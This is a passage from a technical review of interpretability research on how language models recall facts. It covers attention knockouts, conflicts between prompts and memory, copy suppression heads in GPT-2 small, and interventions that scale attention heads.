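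|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| Subject | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| All non-subject positions | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| All except the last subject token and the last position itself | 44.4% | 34.8% |

In GPT-2 XL, two positions are enough to recover part of the loss. This fits the idea that the last position carries the relation and the last subject token carries the attributes. The same two positions recover much less in GPT-J.

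When an attention block extracted an answer from a subject, that answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the heads do more than copy the top-ranked token. "Apple" can therefore rank low at "iPhone" and still rank first at "by". Extraction also depends on enrichment. When the researchers fed later attention blocks the subject's vectors from an early layer, the extraction rate fell by up to half. Using early vectors from the other positions reduced it less.

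Some of the knowledge may be in the attention weights. For 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose matrix $W_V W_O$ links a token of the subject directly to the answer. One head in layer 37 of GPT-2 XL, for example, links "iPod" to "Macintosh" and "Apple". The figures are approximate because they computed these links from input embeddings, while a head in layer 37 receives vectors that 36 layers have already changed. If the figures are roughly right, the link between a product and its maker is partly in the weights of upper attention heads, which we would not have expected from the tracing results or the ROME edits.

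### Why the order of the two flows matters

The vector at "iPhone" can't reflect a relation that comes after it, so the model has to select among the attributes later, at a position with access to both the subject and the relation. If information from the subject reached the last position before information about the relation did, the model would have no basis for selecting an attribute there.

The late peak for the subject fits this, and it appeared in the same layers when the prompt stated the relation first. In those prompts the subject's vector could already reflect the question, so the order is not just a result of word position.

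Hochman and colleagues found that work on the subject can usually stop around layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B. This early enrichment is compatible with late extraction, because later positions evidently still read the subject's vector after the work there is finished. When Hochman and colleagues ran their shortest paths and then replaced the subject's vector with another subject's in all the layers above, both Llama and Qwen3 8B lost the right answer in more than 99% of cases.

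Classifier results also support a separate route for the relation. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) trained a linear classifier to identify which of five relations a text expresses, using the attention heads' outputs just before the answer. With the full outputs, it was right 90% to 91% of the time in three Llama models and one Qwen model. With only the part of each output that came from the last subject token, accuracy fell to about 65%. Guessing would give 20%, and the subject probably helps because some relations only apply to people and others only to places. The classifier shows what information is available at that point, but the model may not use that information.

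### Other languages and longer answers

Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, repeated the knockouts on three multilingual models. XGLM and EuroLLM generate text from left to right, like GPT-2, while mT5 has a separate encoder that processes the input before a decoder generates the answer. In all three, and in every language with enough data, the flow of information from the subject to the last position was most critical in later layers, as in English.

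The results for the relation were less regular. In XGLM, blocking the non-subject positions hurt predictions most in the early layers, but the harm continued through the final layer. In EuroLLM and mT5, blocking them hurt predictions in two separate ranges of layers, one early and one late. Fierro and colleagues conclude that knockouts alone can't establish the path the relation takes, since non-subject positions may carry other information too.

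They got a clearer answer by moving the vector at the last position from one prompt to another. For example, they would take the vector from "The capital of France is" and insert it at the same layer into "The language spoken in Germany is". At some middle layers, the output became "Berlin". The inserted vector must have contained the relation "capital of" but not yet the answer "Paris", and the model applied that relation to the subject of the new prompt. This is the order that Geva and colleagues proposed, and this experiment supports it without blocking attention.

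Blocking attention also showed when the output language reaches the last position. In the left-to-right models XGLM and EuroLLM, the last position encodes the relation first and the output language later, just before extraction. In mT5, the two arrive at about the same time. MLP blocks also did much of the extraction in XGLM and EuroLLM, except in English, where attention dominated. The division of labour described in *Dissecting Recall*, with MLPs for enrichment and attention for extraction, is therefore partly specific to English.

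When a model gets a fact wrong in a language other than English, it may not be using the route it uses in English. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) identified the five attention heads that matter most for recalling a given type of fact in English and disabled them. Disabling them made almost no difference on non-English prompts that the model had answered incorrectly. Adding examples in the prompt's language brought the heads back into use.

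*Tracing and Dissecting How LLMs Recall Factual Knowledge for Real World Questions* (Wang, Wan et al., 2025) examines answers that take several sentences. When asked whether Harry Potter can book a flight on Asiana Airlines, Gemma 2 9B writes that Harry Potter is a fictional character, that fictional characters cannot book flights, and that the answer is no. The model recalls the deciding fact partway through its own text, where it has to produce "fictional" rather than another true description such as "wizard".

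They traced backwards from the answer, using activation patching to find the influential attention heads and the logit lens to read what those heads wrote. Both "fictional" and "wizard" were readable at "Harry Potter" in the question and again at the end of the question, where "fictional" had become more prominent. Attention heads carried both to the position where the model answers, and a late MLP block then boosted the correct one. Disabling that block, in layer 37 of Gemma, lowered the probability of the chosen word by 42%. Disabling the corresponding block in Llama 2 7B, in layer 20, lowered it by 52%. Disabling the ten most important attention heads reduced probabilities by 30% to 60%, while disabling ten random heads reduced them by at most 2%.

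So enrichment and extraction reappear in longer answers, but Wang and colleagues attribute the final choice to an MLP, while the original account attributes it to attention. The difference matters in practice. Of Gemma's 167 wrong answers in one set of questions, 74% involved an irrelevant or incorrect attribute, and the correct one was usually among the model's top five candidates. For instance, the model described Persephone as goddess of the underworld when a question about landscape architecture called for her connection with vegetation.

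Enrichment at the subject was less prominent on two other sets of questions. Wang and colleagues presume this is because those questions already contain the relevant facts. If so, text in the prompt can reduce recall at the subject even when it doesn't contradict anything.

### When the prompt contradicts memory

The false statement might weaken recall of "Apple" at "iPhone", or it might leave that recall intact and replace "Apple" with "Google" only at the last position. Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*, tested these two possibilities on vision-language models, which accept both text and images.

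Their prompts imitate a system that retrieves documents before it answers. For example, a passage falsely claims that the Eiffel Tower is in Tokyo, and the prompt then names the tower or shows a photograph of it and asks where it is. The benchmark has 37,970 such pairs about celebrities, buildings and artworks. For each of seven models, the researchers kept only the pairs in which the model recognised the image and knew the true fact, which left between 1,088 and 2,600 pairs per model.

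Models stuck to memory far more often when they saw the subject in a picture. These are the percentages of answers from memory in the three models and three types of question that the researchers studied most closely:

| Model | Input | Celebrity's occupation | Building's country | Artwork's artist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Name | 9.7 | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Image | 24.6 | 83.0 | 37.4 |
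| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Name | 25.6 | 21.8 | 4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Image | 60.7 | 34.8 | 52.2 |
| Ministral 3 8B | Name | 48.9 | 88.8 | 25.9 |
| Ministral 3 8B | Image | 77.2 | 98.9 | 74.5 |

To see what happens inside, Paraselli and colleagues measured the model's preference for memory as

$$M = \log P(\text{memory answer}) - \log P(\text{prompt's answer})$$

$M$ has the opposite sign to the counterfactual margin, so a higher $M$ favours the true answer. They first removed the MLP outputs at the subject's tokens in the question, five layers at a time. Doing this in early or middle layers shifted the models strongly towards the prompt's answer when the subject was an image, but changed little when it was a name. The MLPs at an image evidently promote the remembered fact, as they do in ordinary recall, but contribute much less at a name.

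MLPs may always promote facts less for names than for images, or the false statement may switch them off when the subject is a name. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers blocked the subject's tokens in the question from attending to the retrieved passage, from the lowest layer up to layer $k$, and left every other connection intact. The last position could still attend to "Tokyo" in every layer, so the block should have had no effect if the passage affected the model only at that position.

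For names, the block shifted the preference strongly towards memory. The researchers then repeated the block while holding the MLP outputs at the subject to their values from the unblocked run, and most of the shift disappeared. So the passage influences the subject's position mainly by changing the MLP outputs there. For images, the block caused only a small shift, and restoring the MLP outputs had little further effect.

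Since $M$ is a difference, this last result could come either from weakened recall or from the MLPs actively supporting "Tokyo". Weakened recall fits the results better, because if the MLPs had been supporting "Tokyo", removing them should have pushed the models towards "Paris", and for names it made little difference.

At least in these models, a textual conflict begins well before the last position. The last position still matters because the answer has to get there, but the experiment doesn't measure how much that position adds on its own. The result is consistent with the lens readings in which the two answers separate only in the second half of the network, because those readings come from the last position, where an early change at the subject may show up many layers later.

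The false answer seems to take a more direct route. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, 2026) tested facts that a user states in the prompt, such as a dog's name. The model read the value from the position where the user had stated it, and the subject's position contained no copy. In that test, the model had no memorized answer that competed with the stated one. But together with the previous results, the test suggests that in a prompt like "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google", the last token might read "Google" directly from the attribute position, while the second "iPhone" carries a weaker signal for "Apple" than usual.

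At the first "iPhone", which comes before "Google", MLPs can enrich the subject as they would in any sentence. Paraselli and colleagues suspect that something similar happens in their own prompts. The shift towards memory was often largest when they blocked attention to the passage only up to the middle layers, and slightly smaller when they blocked the later layers too. Late attention to the passage may therefore also bring in some remembered facts.

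### Timing, and where suppression fails

Paraselli and colleagues attribute the weaker suppression for images to timing. A model needs many layers to turn a picture of the Eiffel Tower into something like the concept. By the time it could connect the picture with the passage, the early MLPs would already have run. To test this, they ran the model without the false passage, took the vectors at the image from the upper half of the network, and inserted them into the first layer of a run with the passage. The share of answers from memory fell, ultimately to nearly the level for names.

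When the passage paired a photograph of a building with "The entity pictured is located in Tokyo" and the question named the building, models answered from memory more often. They followed the passage more often when the question repeated the photograph, but a different photograph of the same building worked less well. The suppression seems to require the early layers to represent the subject similarly in the question and the passage.

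Not every case follows the pattern. Gemma 3 27B shows almost no gap between names and images, and blocking attention moves its answers towards memory for both, so it apparently suppresses recall for both. For questions about birth years, removing the MLPs didn't move answers towards the passage with either names or images. Some models also suppress recall only partly. Ministral 3 8B, for example, answers 88.8% of the questions about named buildings from memory. Nobody has yet shown that GPT-2 small does any of this on the "Redefine" prompts, which repeat a sentence instead of asking a question as these prompts do.

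### Indirect routes and unusual states

A knockout blocks a direct connection for a range of layers, but the subject's information may already have crossed in an earlier layer, or it may pass through another word. For example, "developed" can attend to "iPhone", and "by" can then attend to "developed". Geva and colleagues call this leakage and block several layers at once because of it. A large drop still shows that the blocked connection matters, but a small drop doesn't rule out that the information reached the last token.

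An indirect route needs very few layers to form. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026) blocked the words around a name from attending to it. Models could often still identify the entity but no longer reproduced the exact tokens, and might give a longer form of Tolkien's name instead of "Tolkien". Restoring attention in one or two layers was enough for the surrounding words to pick up the information needed for copying. Hochman and colleagues found that about half of the first paths in Llama 3.1 8B, and 64% in Qwen3 8B, needed at least one layer to send information about the subject to later words. In the image study, words between the passage and the subject could have relayed the false claim past the block, so the passage may influence the subject more than the measurements show.

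Blocking also changes the remaining attention weights, because they must still add up to one, and the resulting state may not resemble any that occurred in training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head at "by" gives 0.5 of its attention to "The", 0.3 to "iPhone" and 0.2 to the rest. Blocking "iPhone" raises the other two shares to 0.71 and 0.29. If "The" is blocked instead, the share of "iPhone" rises to 0.6, which doubles that token's contribution to the head's output.

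This is a real problem for the first token of a prompt. Geva and colleagues found that hiding it from the last position substantially lowers the answer's probability, whatever the token is. CounterFact subjects often come first in the sentence, so part of the 60% drop came from this effect. When they left the first token visible, the largest drop from blocking the subject was 40%. In GPT-J, the drop from blocking the relation across layers 5 to 20 shrank from about 20% to less than 5%. The drops for subject and relation still peaked in different layers.

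The size of a drop also depends on the width of the window. Geva and colleagues tried windows of 1 to 21 layers and found that wider ones caused larger drops. In GPT-2 XL, blocking the relation at a single layer had no noticeable effect. The position of the peaks across layers is therefore more informative than their height.

A drop in an answer's probability doesn't show what the model would say instead, so the intervention may have broken the model. Paraselli and colleagues checked for this by counting answers that matched neither memory nor the passage, which stayed below 10% when they blocked attention. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026), which uses knockouts to study how a model reads a list of options, adds controls that block other kinds of connection in the same layers. For the iPhone prompt, a comparable control would be to block attention from the final "by" to an unrelated word and measure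 how much of the drop that alone causes.

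## What individual attention heads write at the last token

A knockout blocks every head in a layer at once, and the counterfactual margins from the lens readings cover whole blocks, so neither can separate heads that have opposite effects. In layer 10, for example, two heads strongly favour "Google" over "Apple" and another strongly favours "Apple". Scoring heads one at a time separates these effects and shows that most of the opposition to the false answer comes from two heads that read the word "Google" itself.

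### Scoring a head by source token

Direct logit attribution applies the output projection to one head's output at the last position, which gives the amount that the head adds to each token's logit. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, split this score further, by source token, since a head's output is a weighted sum over the positions it attends to. For a head at the last position $N$ and a vocabulary token $t$, the score is

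$$\text{DLA}(t) = \sum_{j \le N} A_{Nj}\,(x_j W_V W_O)\cdot u_t$$

Here $u_t$ is the column of the output projection for token $t$. As before, $A_{Nj}$ are the head's attention weights and $W_V W_O$ is its output matrix.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head at the final "by" divides its attention between two words:

| Source | Attention | Added to "Google" | Added to "Apple" |
|---|---|---|---|
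| iPhone | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0 = 0 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 |
| Google | 0.8 | 0.8 × (−2) = −1.6 | 0.8 × 0 = 0 |
| Whole head | 1 | −1.6 | 0.2 |

The head's counterfactual margin is 

Suppose a head lowers the false answer's score by 1.6 and raises the score of "Apple" by 0.2. Its margin, the change in the false answer's score minus the change in the true answer's, is −1.6 − 0.2 = −1.8, so it favours "Apple". A head that attended only to "iPhone" and added 1.8 to "Apple" would have the same margin, but it would be recalling the true answer, while the first head mostly lowers the false one.

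The split by source can credit the wrong word, because the vector at a position already includes whatever earlier heads moved there. A contribution from "developed" may actually come from "iPhone". Chughtai and colleagues warn that this could mislead in longer prompts, where a model may store information at the words in between. The score also covers only direct effects, and this limit matters a lot for the heads that oppose "Google".

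### Recall as a sum of weak contributions

Chughtai and colleagues mainly studied Pythia-2.8B, on prompts without a false statement, such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". Their dataset was small and handwritten, and they counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens. They found four kinds of component that raise the right answer's score at the last position.

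Subject heads attend to "Colosseum" and write things that are true of it, such as "Italy" or "Rome", even when the question is about something else. For example, given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one such head still considerably raises the score of "basketball". Relation heads attend to "country of" and raise the scores of many countries, largely regardless of which landmark the prompt names. Patching the top relation heads to test whether they depend on the subject did not reduce performance on average. Mixed heads do both, and splitting their output by source token separates the two contributions. The MLP blocks at the last position behave much like relation heads but raise the scores of a wider range of answers.

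(The boundary between these kinds of head is a convention. A subject head adds, on average, more than ten times as much to the right answer from the subject's tokens as from the relation's. For a relation head the ratio is reversed, and every head in between counts as mixed.)

None of these components has to identify the answer alone. With invented numbers again:

| Added by | Italy | Rome | Spain |
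|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation heads and MLP blocks | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Subject heads raise the country and the city equally, while relation heads raise "Italy" and "Spain" equally. Adding their outputs puts the logit for "Italy" two points above those for the city and "Spain", which makes "Italy" about seven times as probable as either. Chughtai and colleagues call this the additive motif, in which several components each raise the right answer, differ in which other answers they raise, and do better together than any does alone. They speculate that it is easier for models to combine several shallow computations than to learn one with more steps.

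This changes the account of extraction in *Dissecting Recall*, where upper heads use the relation to extract the requested attribute. Some heads in Pythia-2.8B extract an attribute other than the requested one, and the correct attribute emerges only when the model adds up all the contributions. The relation can still influence subject heads by changing how strongly they attend to the subject.

The counterfactual margin can also miss heads that raise the logits of both answers. Apple and Google are both companies, so a relation head that responds to "developed by" would probably raise both logits, and its margin would be close to zero however much it contributed to "Apple". Chughtai and colleagues make the same objection to earlier work on the John and Mary task, which compares the logits of two names and so explains how the model chooses between them but not why it predicts a name at all.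 A ranking of heads by margin therefore lists the heads that separate the two answers, and it may omit most of the heads that make "Apple" a candidate.

### Heads for and against "Google"

Ortu and colleagues computed this ranking for GPT-2 small, averaging over their "Redefine" prompts. L9H6 means head 6 in layer 9, with both numbers starting from 0. L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 and L10H10 strongly favour the counterfactual token. L9H6 and L9H9 together account for 65% of layer 9's margin, and L7H2 and L7H10 together account for 75% of layer 7's.

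The negative contributions, which favour the factual answer, are even more concentrated. Two of the network's 144 heads supply about 70% of them, with 33% from L10H7 and 37% from L11H10. L11H10 is in the last layer, and its contribution explains why that layer's attention block favours the factual answer when most others don't.

All the heads with large margins attend mainly to the attribute position, where "Google" appears in the prompt. Even the heads that favour "Apple" attend mainly there rather than to "iPhone". From that position, the copying heads raise the logit of "Google", while L10H7 and L11H10 lower it. These two heads add −1.13 and −1.05 to the logit of the false answer, the lowest values of any heads in the model. Their contributions to the true answer are below the average for their layers, so an unusually large boost to "Apple" can't explain their negative margins. Ortu and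 colleagues suggest that lowering the logit of a word in the prompt may be easier to learn than raising the logit of one the model has to recall.

When Ortu and colleagues removed both heads, the share of prompts on which the factual answer wins fell from 4.13% to 0.65%, a drop of about five-sixths. Campregher and colleagues set only the two heads' attention to the attribute position to zero and got almost exactly the same rates, with factual answers falling from 412 to 65 in 10,000 prompts. Unless Ortu and colleagues removed the heads in the same way, the match suggests that nearly all of the heads' influence on which answer wins comes from that position.

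The opposite intervention is further evidence that the heads suppress the counterfactual answer and do little else. Dotsinski and colleagues multiplied the same attention weights by five on prompts that state the falsehood and then ask a question. Counterfactual answers fell from 2,171 to 175, but factual answers rose only from 2,158 to 2,751. On the remaining 1,400 or so prompts, GPT-2 gave neither answer. If the heads had been supplying the factual answer, most of the lost counterfactual answers should have become factual ones.

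In Pythia-6.9B, the heads that most favour the factual answer are L17H28, L20H18 and L21H8, and they also attend to the attribute position. Dotsinski and colleagues reproduced the pattern in both models and found more specialised heads in Pythia, which has 1,024 heads. Capital cities may be an exception. Ortu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick that used prompts about capitals and found more heads that can promote the factual answer, some in early layers. They suggest that their own study found fewer, more specialised heads because it covered a broader range of topics.

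None of this explains where the logit of "Apple" comes from, since the two opposing heads work by lowering "Google". The additive account offers a plausible answer, which is that many components may each add a little to "Apple". Those that add as much to "Google" do not change the margin between the two logits. However, Chughtai and colleagues tested this account in another model and without conflicting statements.

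### How a head suppresses a copy

The behaviour of L10H7 was less surprising because *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) had already explained what this head does on ordinary web text. In the paper's example, "All's fair in love and", early parts of GPT-2 small predict "love" again because it has just appeared. L10H7 lowers the logit of "love", which makes the correct word, "war", more likely.

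On the iPhone prompt, copy suppression would work as follows.

1. Copying heads in earlier layers bring "Google" to the final "by", and the vector there begins to predict it.
2. L10H7 compares this vector with the vectors at earlier positions. The prediction of "Google" matches the position where "Google" appears, so the head attends there.
3. The head's output matrix turns what it reads at that position into a vector that lowers the logit of "Google".

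An induction head finds its target by matching the words that came before it. A copy suppression head instead matches the word that the model is about to output, so it doesn't need a repeated phrase. It relies on an earlier component having predicted that word, which is why such heads sit late in the network.

McDougall and colleagues used the model's weights to check the second and third steps. For every token in the vocabulary, they calculated what L10H7 would write if it attended to that token alone. For 84.70% of tokens, the token itself was among the ten whose logits fell most. They then calculated which token the head would attend to most if it were given a prediction of a single token. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the head would attend most to the predicted token.

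A further test of this second result indicates that the head responds to predictions. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for input and output, so the head might instead have been attending to any word that resembles the one at its own position. But when the researchers repeated the calculation with the vector of an input word in place of a predicted one, the match was much weaker.

They also looked at real text, sampling from the 5% of predictions where L10H7 most reduced the model's error. All three steps were present in 80% of the sample. In one passage, about Adobe users who "picked easy-to-guess Adobe passwords", the model tended to repeat "Adobe" right after the second "Adobe", and the head counteracted this.

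### How much of L10H7 this explains

To find out how much L10H7 does besides copy suppression, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything else from its output and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

1. They replaced the head's direct contribution to the logits with its average value and compared the resulting predictions with the original ones. Their measure was the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ.
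2. They restored part of the output. For each earlier word, they kept only the component that lowers that same word's logit. They also kept it only for the 5% of earlier words that the model was predicting most strongly at the current position.
3. They averaged both divergences over a large sample of web text and computed the share of the head's effect that the restored part preserves:

$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{head removed}}}$$

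Restricting both what the head writes and which words it reads preserved 76.9% of its effect. Restricting only what it writes preserved 81.1%, and restricting only which words it reads preserved 95.2%. In the 1% of cases where removing the head changed the predictions most, copy suppression accounted for 88.1% of its effect.

Few components of a language model have been described so thoroughly, but the 77% figure covers only the head's direct effect on the output, which is most of its effect on the model's error. It also takes the head's actual attention weights as given. McDougall and colleagues don't explain exactly when the head suppresses a copy or how strongly, and they found that its attention depends on more than the predicted word. Explaining why the model favors "Apple" over "Google" on one prompt and "Google" over "Apple" on another would require those details.

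### A second head as backup

L11H10 also suppresses copies, though less than L10H7 does, according to *All's Fair in Love and Love*, the blog post that accompanies the paper. L11H10 is one layer later, so how much it suppresses "Google" depends on how much L10H7 has already lowered that prediction. Removing L10H7 leaves the prediction strong, and L11H10 then suppresses it more.

McDougall and colleagues tested this by cutting L10H7's influence on later components while leaving its direct effect on the output in place. L11H10 then suppressed the copy even though L10H7 had already done so. The model's error increased about twice as much as it did when they left the path to L11H10 intact, but the KL divergence barely changed, which they found surprising.

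Removing L10H7 alone would therefore understate the importance of copy suppression, which makes the joint removal by Ortu and colleagues the better test.

Because of the same dependence, the copying heads' margins for "Google" don't measure how much the answer would change without them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that L9H9 adds 2 to the logit of "Google" and the suppression heads respond by subtracting 0.5. Direct attribution gives L9H9 a score of 2, but removing it would lower the logit by only 1.5. McDougall and colleagues measured such compensation on the John and Mary task. When they removed the three main heads that copy the right name, later heads made up for part of the loss. Reduced suppression by L10H7 and L11H10 accounted for 39% of that compensation, and much of the rest came from heads that normally contribute little but began to copy the name themselves.

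### Do the opposing heads detect falsehood?

L10H7 and L11H10 help the true answer on "Redefine" prompts. They might do this either by detecting a false statement and suppressing it, or by suppressing any word that the model is about to copy. Every "Redefine" prompt states a falsehood, so these prompts can't distinguish the two explanations.

Campregher and colleagues changed the prompts to state the truth, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". Heads that suppress only falsehoods should not suppress "Apple" here. They then multiplied the heads' attention to the stated answer. The share of factual answers fell steadily, in GPT-2 to below 90% with a factor of five and below 70% with a factor of ten. It also fell below 70% when they multiplied the attention of Pythia-6.9B's three opposing heads by ten, and that model mostly continued with "the" or "also" instead.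 They conclude that the heads suppress copying in general.

Wiegman and colleagues reach a different conclusion about GPT-2. They describe the same heads as "copy regulators" that reduce the copying of counterfactual information and increase the copying of factual information. On this view, the heads' effect on a copied word depends on whether the word matches what the model has memorised.

The two conclusions are hard to reconcile if both concern the word stated in the prompt. Multiplying a head's attention to a position scales what the head adds from that position without changing its sign. If L10H7 directly raised a correctly stated "Apple", strengthening its attention should have raised "Apple" further, apart from side effects on normalisation and later layers. But "reward" could refer to something else.

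The gain for the true answer could be only relative. A head that lowers the score of "Google" makes every other token more probable, including the true answer, "Apple". A measure based on probabilities would therefore show a benefit to "Apple" even if the head wrote nothing about it. Wiegman and colleagues added softmax-normalised scores to their analysis, but their conclusion may not depend on them.

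A head could also raise the true answer by attending to the subject, if the subject's name contains that answer. With "Microsoft Office 2007", for example, it could lower the false company at the attribute position and raise "Microsoft" from the subject. Campregher and colleagues strengthened only the attention to the stated answer, so their test would have missed this. It seems unlikely for L10H7, whose weights lower nearly every word it attends to. Still, when Campregher and colleagues strengthened the two heads on the original prompts, GPT-2 switched to the true answer far more often if the subject's name contained it, presumably because the model could simply copy it from there.

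A third possibility is that the heads suppress both kinds of statement but suppress false ones more. The test with true statements doesn't rule this out, because it counts answers. Suppose the heads lower the stated answer by exactly three points, whether it is true or not:

| Prompt states | Stated answer before | Best alternative | Stated answer after | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (false) | 15 | Apple, 13 | 12 | Apple |
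| Apple (true) | 17 | the, 12 | 14 | Apple |

These invented numbers illustrate a real asymmetry. A true answer is supported by memory as well as by copying, so it can remain the top prediction after suppression that would displace a false one. A head that suppresses answers regardless of their truth would therefore seem to leave true ones alone. So even if strengthening these heads displaced false answers more often than true ones, that would not show that the heads detect falsehood.

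A better test would leave the heads at their normal strength and measure how much each one adds to the stated word from the attribute position, once with a true statement and once with a false one. It should use subjects whose names don't contain the answer, and compare only prompts on which the model predicts the stated word equally strongly before layer 10, since L10H7 responds to that prediction. If the heads still lowered false answers more, they would have to be using some information about the fact itself. If the difference disappeared, ordinary copy suppression would be enough to explain both reproductions' results.

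For now, the evidence favours general suppression. L10H7 suppresses copying in repeated sequences of random tokens, which are neither true nor false, more than any other head in GPT-2 small. McDougall and colleagues call this behaviour anti-induction, and Olsson and colleagues had already noticed heads of this kind in large models. L10H7 also scores highest for suppressing the copied name in the John and Mary task, where neither name is more factual than the other.

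Such a head would also be useful when the text contains no planted falsehood, and it wouldn't need to store any facts. McDougall and colleagues discuss three theories of why such heads form, all of which they regard as speculative. The first is that early heads learn to copy words crudely, because a word that has already appeared in a text is more likely to appear again, and later heads learn to correct them. The second is that suppression keeps the model from being overconfident, and L10H7 does make the model's predictions less certain. The third connects the heads to GPT-2's shared input and output matrix, which biases the model towards repeating the current word. This can't be the whole explanation, because Pythia models have separate matrices and also show copy suppression, though more weakly.

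### Heads that depend on the type of answer

What a head writes can depend on a prompt's subject matter even if it doesn't depend on whether the answer is true. To test this, Campregher and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the prompts by the type of thing each one asks about and the type of answer it calls for, such as a location, a language or an organisation. They checked the results by hand, then repeated the attribution for each type separately.

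In GPT-2 small, the margins of the six heads most central to the conflict vary in size with the type of subject and answer, but none changes sign. In sets of 124 prompts that differed from a baseline set in either the type of subject or the type of answer, changing the type of answer altered the margins far more than changing the type of subject. This is expected of heads that read the attribute position, since the word there is an answer and not a subject.

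The heads of Pythia-6.9B are far more specialised. L15H17 favours the counterfactual answer most overall, and L20H18 favours the factual answer most, but several influential heads have a clear effect only on certain types of answer:

| Head | Location | Language | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| L16H17 | little effect | little effect | counterfactual |
| L19H31 | counterfactual | counterfactual | little effect |
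| L20H18 | factual | factual | little effect |
| L21H7 | little effect | little effect | factual |
| L24H5 | counterfactual | factual | little effect |

L24H5 favors the false answer when the answer is a location and the true answer when it is a language. These effects nearly cancel over the whole dataset, where its average margin is 0.03, but its margin has a standard deviation of 0.78 across individual prompts, so it often has a large effect. The direction of L18H10's effect also depends on the type of answer, and its average margin is 0.00. Campregher and colleagues point out that a search for the heads with the largest average margins would miss both.

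They also decomposed each head's output matrix into its strongest directions and projected these onto the vocabulary to see what the head can write. L20H18's directions clearly correspond to places and languages, the types of answer on which it acts, and L24H5's are also geographical. L21H7's words, however, concern food, clothing and hobbies, although it acts on organisations, and L15H17's words are mostly grammatical. Heads that favour the factual answer tend to have more interpretable directions.

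The margin of L24H5 would be worth splitting by source token, as Chughtai and colleagues did for recall. If the head reads the attribute position in both cases, the same head copies places and suppresses languages. But it might read the false answer in one case and the subject in the other. A prompt about the official language of Australia has a place as its subject, and a head with a geographical vocabulary could well respond to that.

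Campregher and colleagues suspect that heads become more specialised as models grow, but two models can't establish a trend. GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B also differ in design and training data, and the researchers recommend testing several sizes within one family. The prompt sets differ too, and the subject's name reveals the answer more often in the GPT-2 set.

Llama 3.1 8B doesn't obviously continue the trend. Dotsinski and colleagues found one head with a large margin, L27H20, which favours the counterfactual answer. Many heads each add a little support for the factual answer, with L28H15 and L31H14 contributing most, and intervening on these heads had only a mild effect. This model may really distribute the computation over more heads. But direct attribution uses the same output projection as the logit lens and may be just as unreliable here. If a later layer has to convert a head's output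 before it affects the logits, that head would get a low score however important it was. The large jump in Llama's last layer could reflect such a conversion.

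## Strengthening or weakening heads to change the answer

Direct attribution leaves out a head's effects through later layers. Researchers measure a head's effect on the final answer by strengthening or weakening the head while the model runs. They can change a single attention weight or the head's whole output, and the two methods can give different results.

### One attention weight or the whole head

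Ortu and colleagues multiply a single weight, the one that the last position $N$ gives to the attribute position $p$:

$$A_{Np} \leftarrow \alpha A_{Np}$$

Multiplying the head's attention weight on "Google" by $\alpha$ after the softmax leaves its other weights unchanged, unlike a knockout. The head's contribution from "Google" becomes $\alpha$ times as large, while its contribution from "iPhone" stays the same. Multiplying the head's whole output by $\alpha$ would scale both.

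Take the invented head from the last section, which gives 0.8 of its attention to "Google" and 0.2 to "iPhone":

| Intervention | Added to "Google" | Added to "Apple" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.6 | 0.2 | −1.8 |
| Weight on "Google" × 5 | −8 | 0.2 | −8.2 |
| Whole output × 5 | −8 | 1 | −9 |
| Whole output × −0.7 | 1.12 | −0.14 | 1.26 |

In the second row, the weight on "Google" is 4 and the head's weights add up to 4.2 instead of 1. In the last row, the negative factor reverses the head's effect, so the head promotes the answer it used to work against.

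### Reversing one head on the capitals task

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, scaled whole heads. They multiplied a head's value vectors, the vectors $x_jW_V$ that it combines, which scales its output by the same factor. (Campregher and colleagues found the description unclear but also concluded that the scaling probably covered all positions.)

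The dataset pairs 248 countries with the capitals of other countries, which gives 62,992 prompts. Each prompt states a false capital, followed by a request for the real one. The researchers had the model write a full sentence and checked which of the two cities it contained. They chose from the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B as follows.

1. They sampled 100 prompts that the model answers from memory and 100 that it answers from the prompt, covering both common and rare place names.
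2. They used direct attribution to find heads that consistently favour one of the two answers.
3. They scaled these candidates by different factors on the same 200 prompts. They kept one memory head and one in-context head, each with the factor that worked best.

Multiplying the output of the memory head, L15H7, by −0.7 (−1.5 in an appendix) worked best for making the model follow the prompt. On the full dataset, this raised the share of answers with the false capital from 26% to 86% (88% in the abstract) and lowered the share with the real capital from 43% to 4%. Weakening this head also removed the recall advantage of countries mentioned often in the training data.

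Shifting answers the other way, toward the real capitals, was harder. Strengthening the memory head raised the share of real capitals only from 43% to 50%, and reversing the in-context head did no better. Yu and colleagues suggest that changing attention alone may not be enough, since MLP blocks hold much of a model's knowledge.

The large effect is also hard to interpret. Before the intervention, 31% of the answers contained neither the true capital nor the false one, and most of these repeated the country's name, for example by calling Antigua and Barbuda its own capital. The drop in such answers was about a third as large as the rise in false capitals. The intervention also changed how the model phrased its answers. The number that began "The capital of [country] is" rose from 7,961 to 57,440, and 92% of those gave the false capital. Yu and colleagues suspect that reversing the head makes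 the model attend more to the prompt and copy from it. If so, the head may affect how the model starts its answer as much as which city it chooses.

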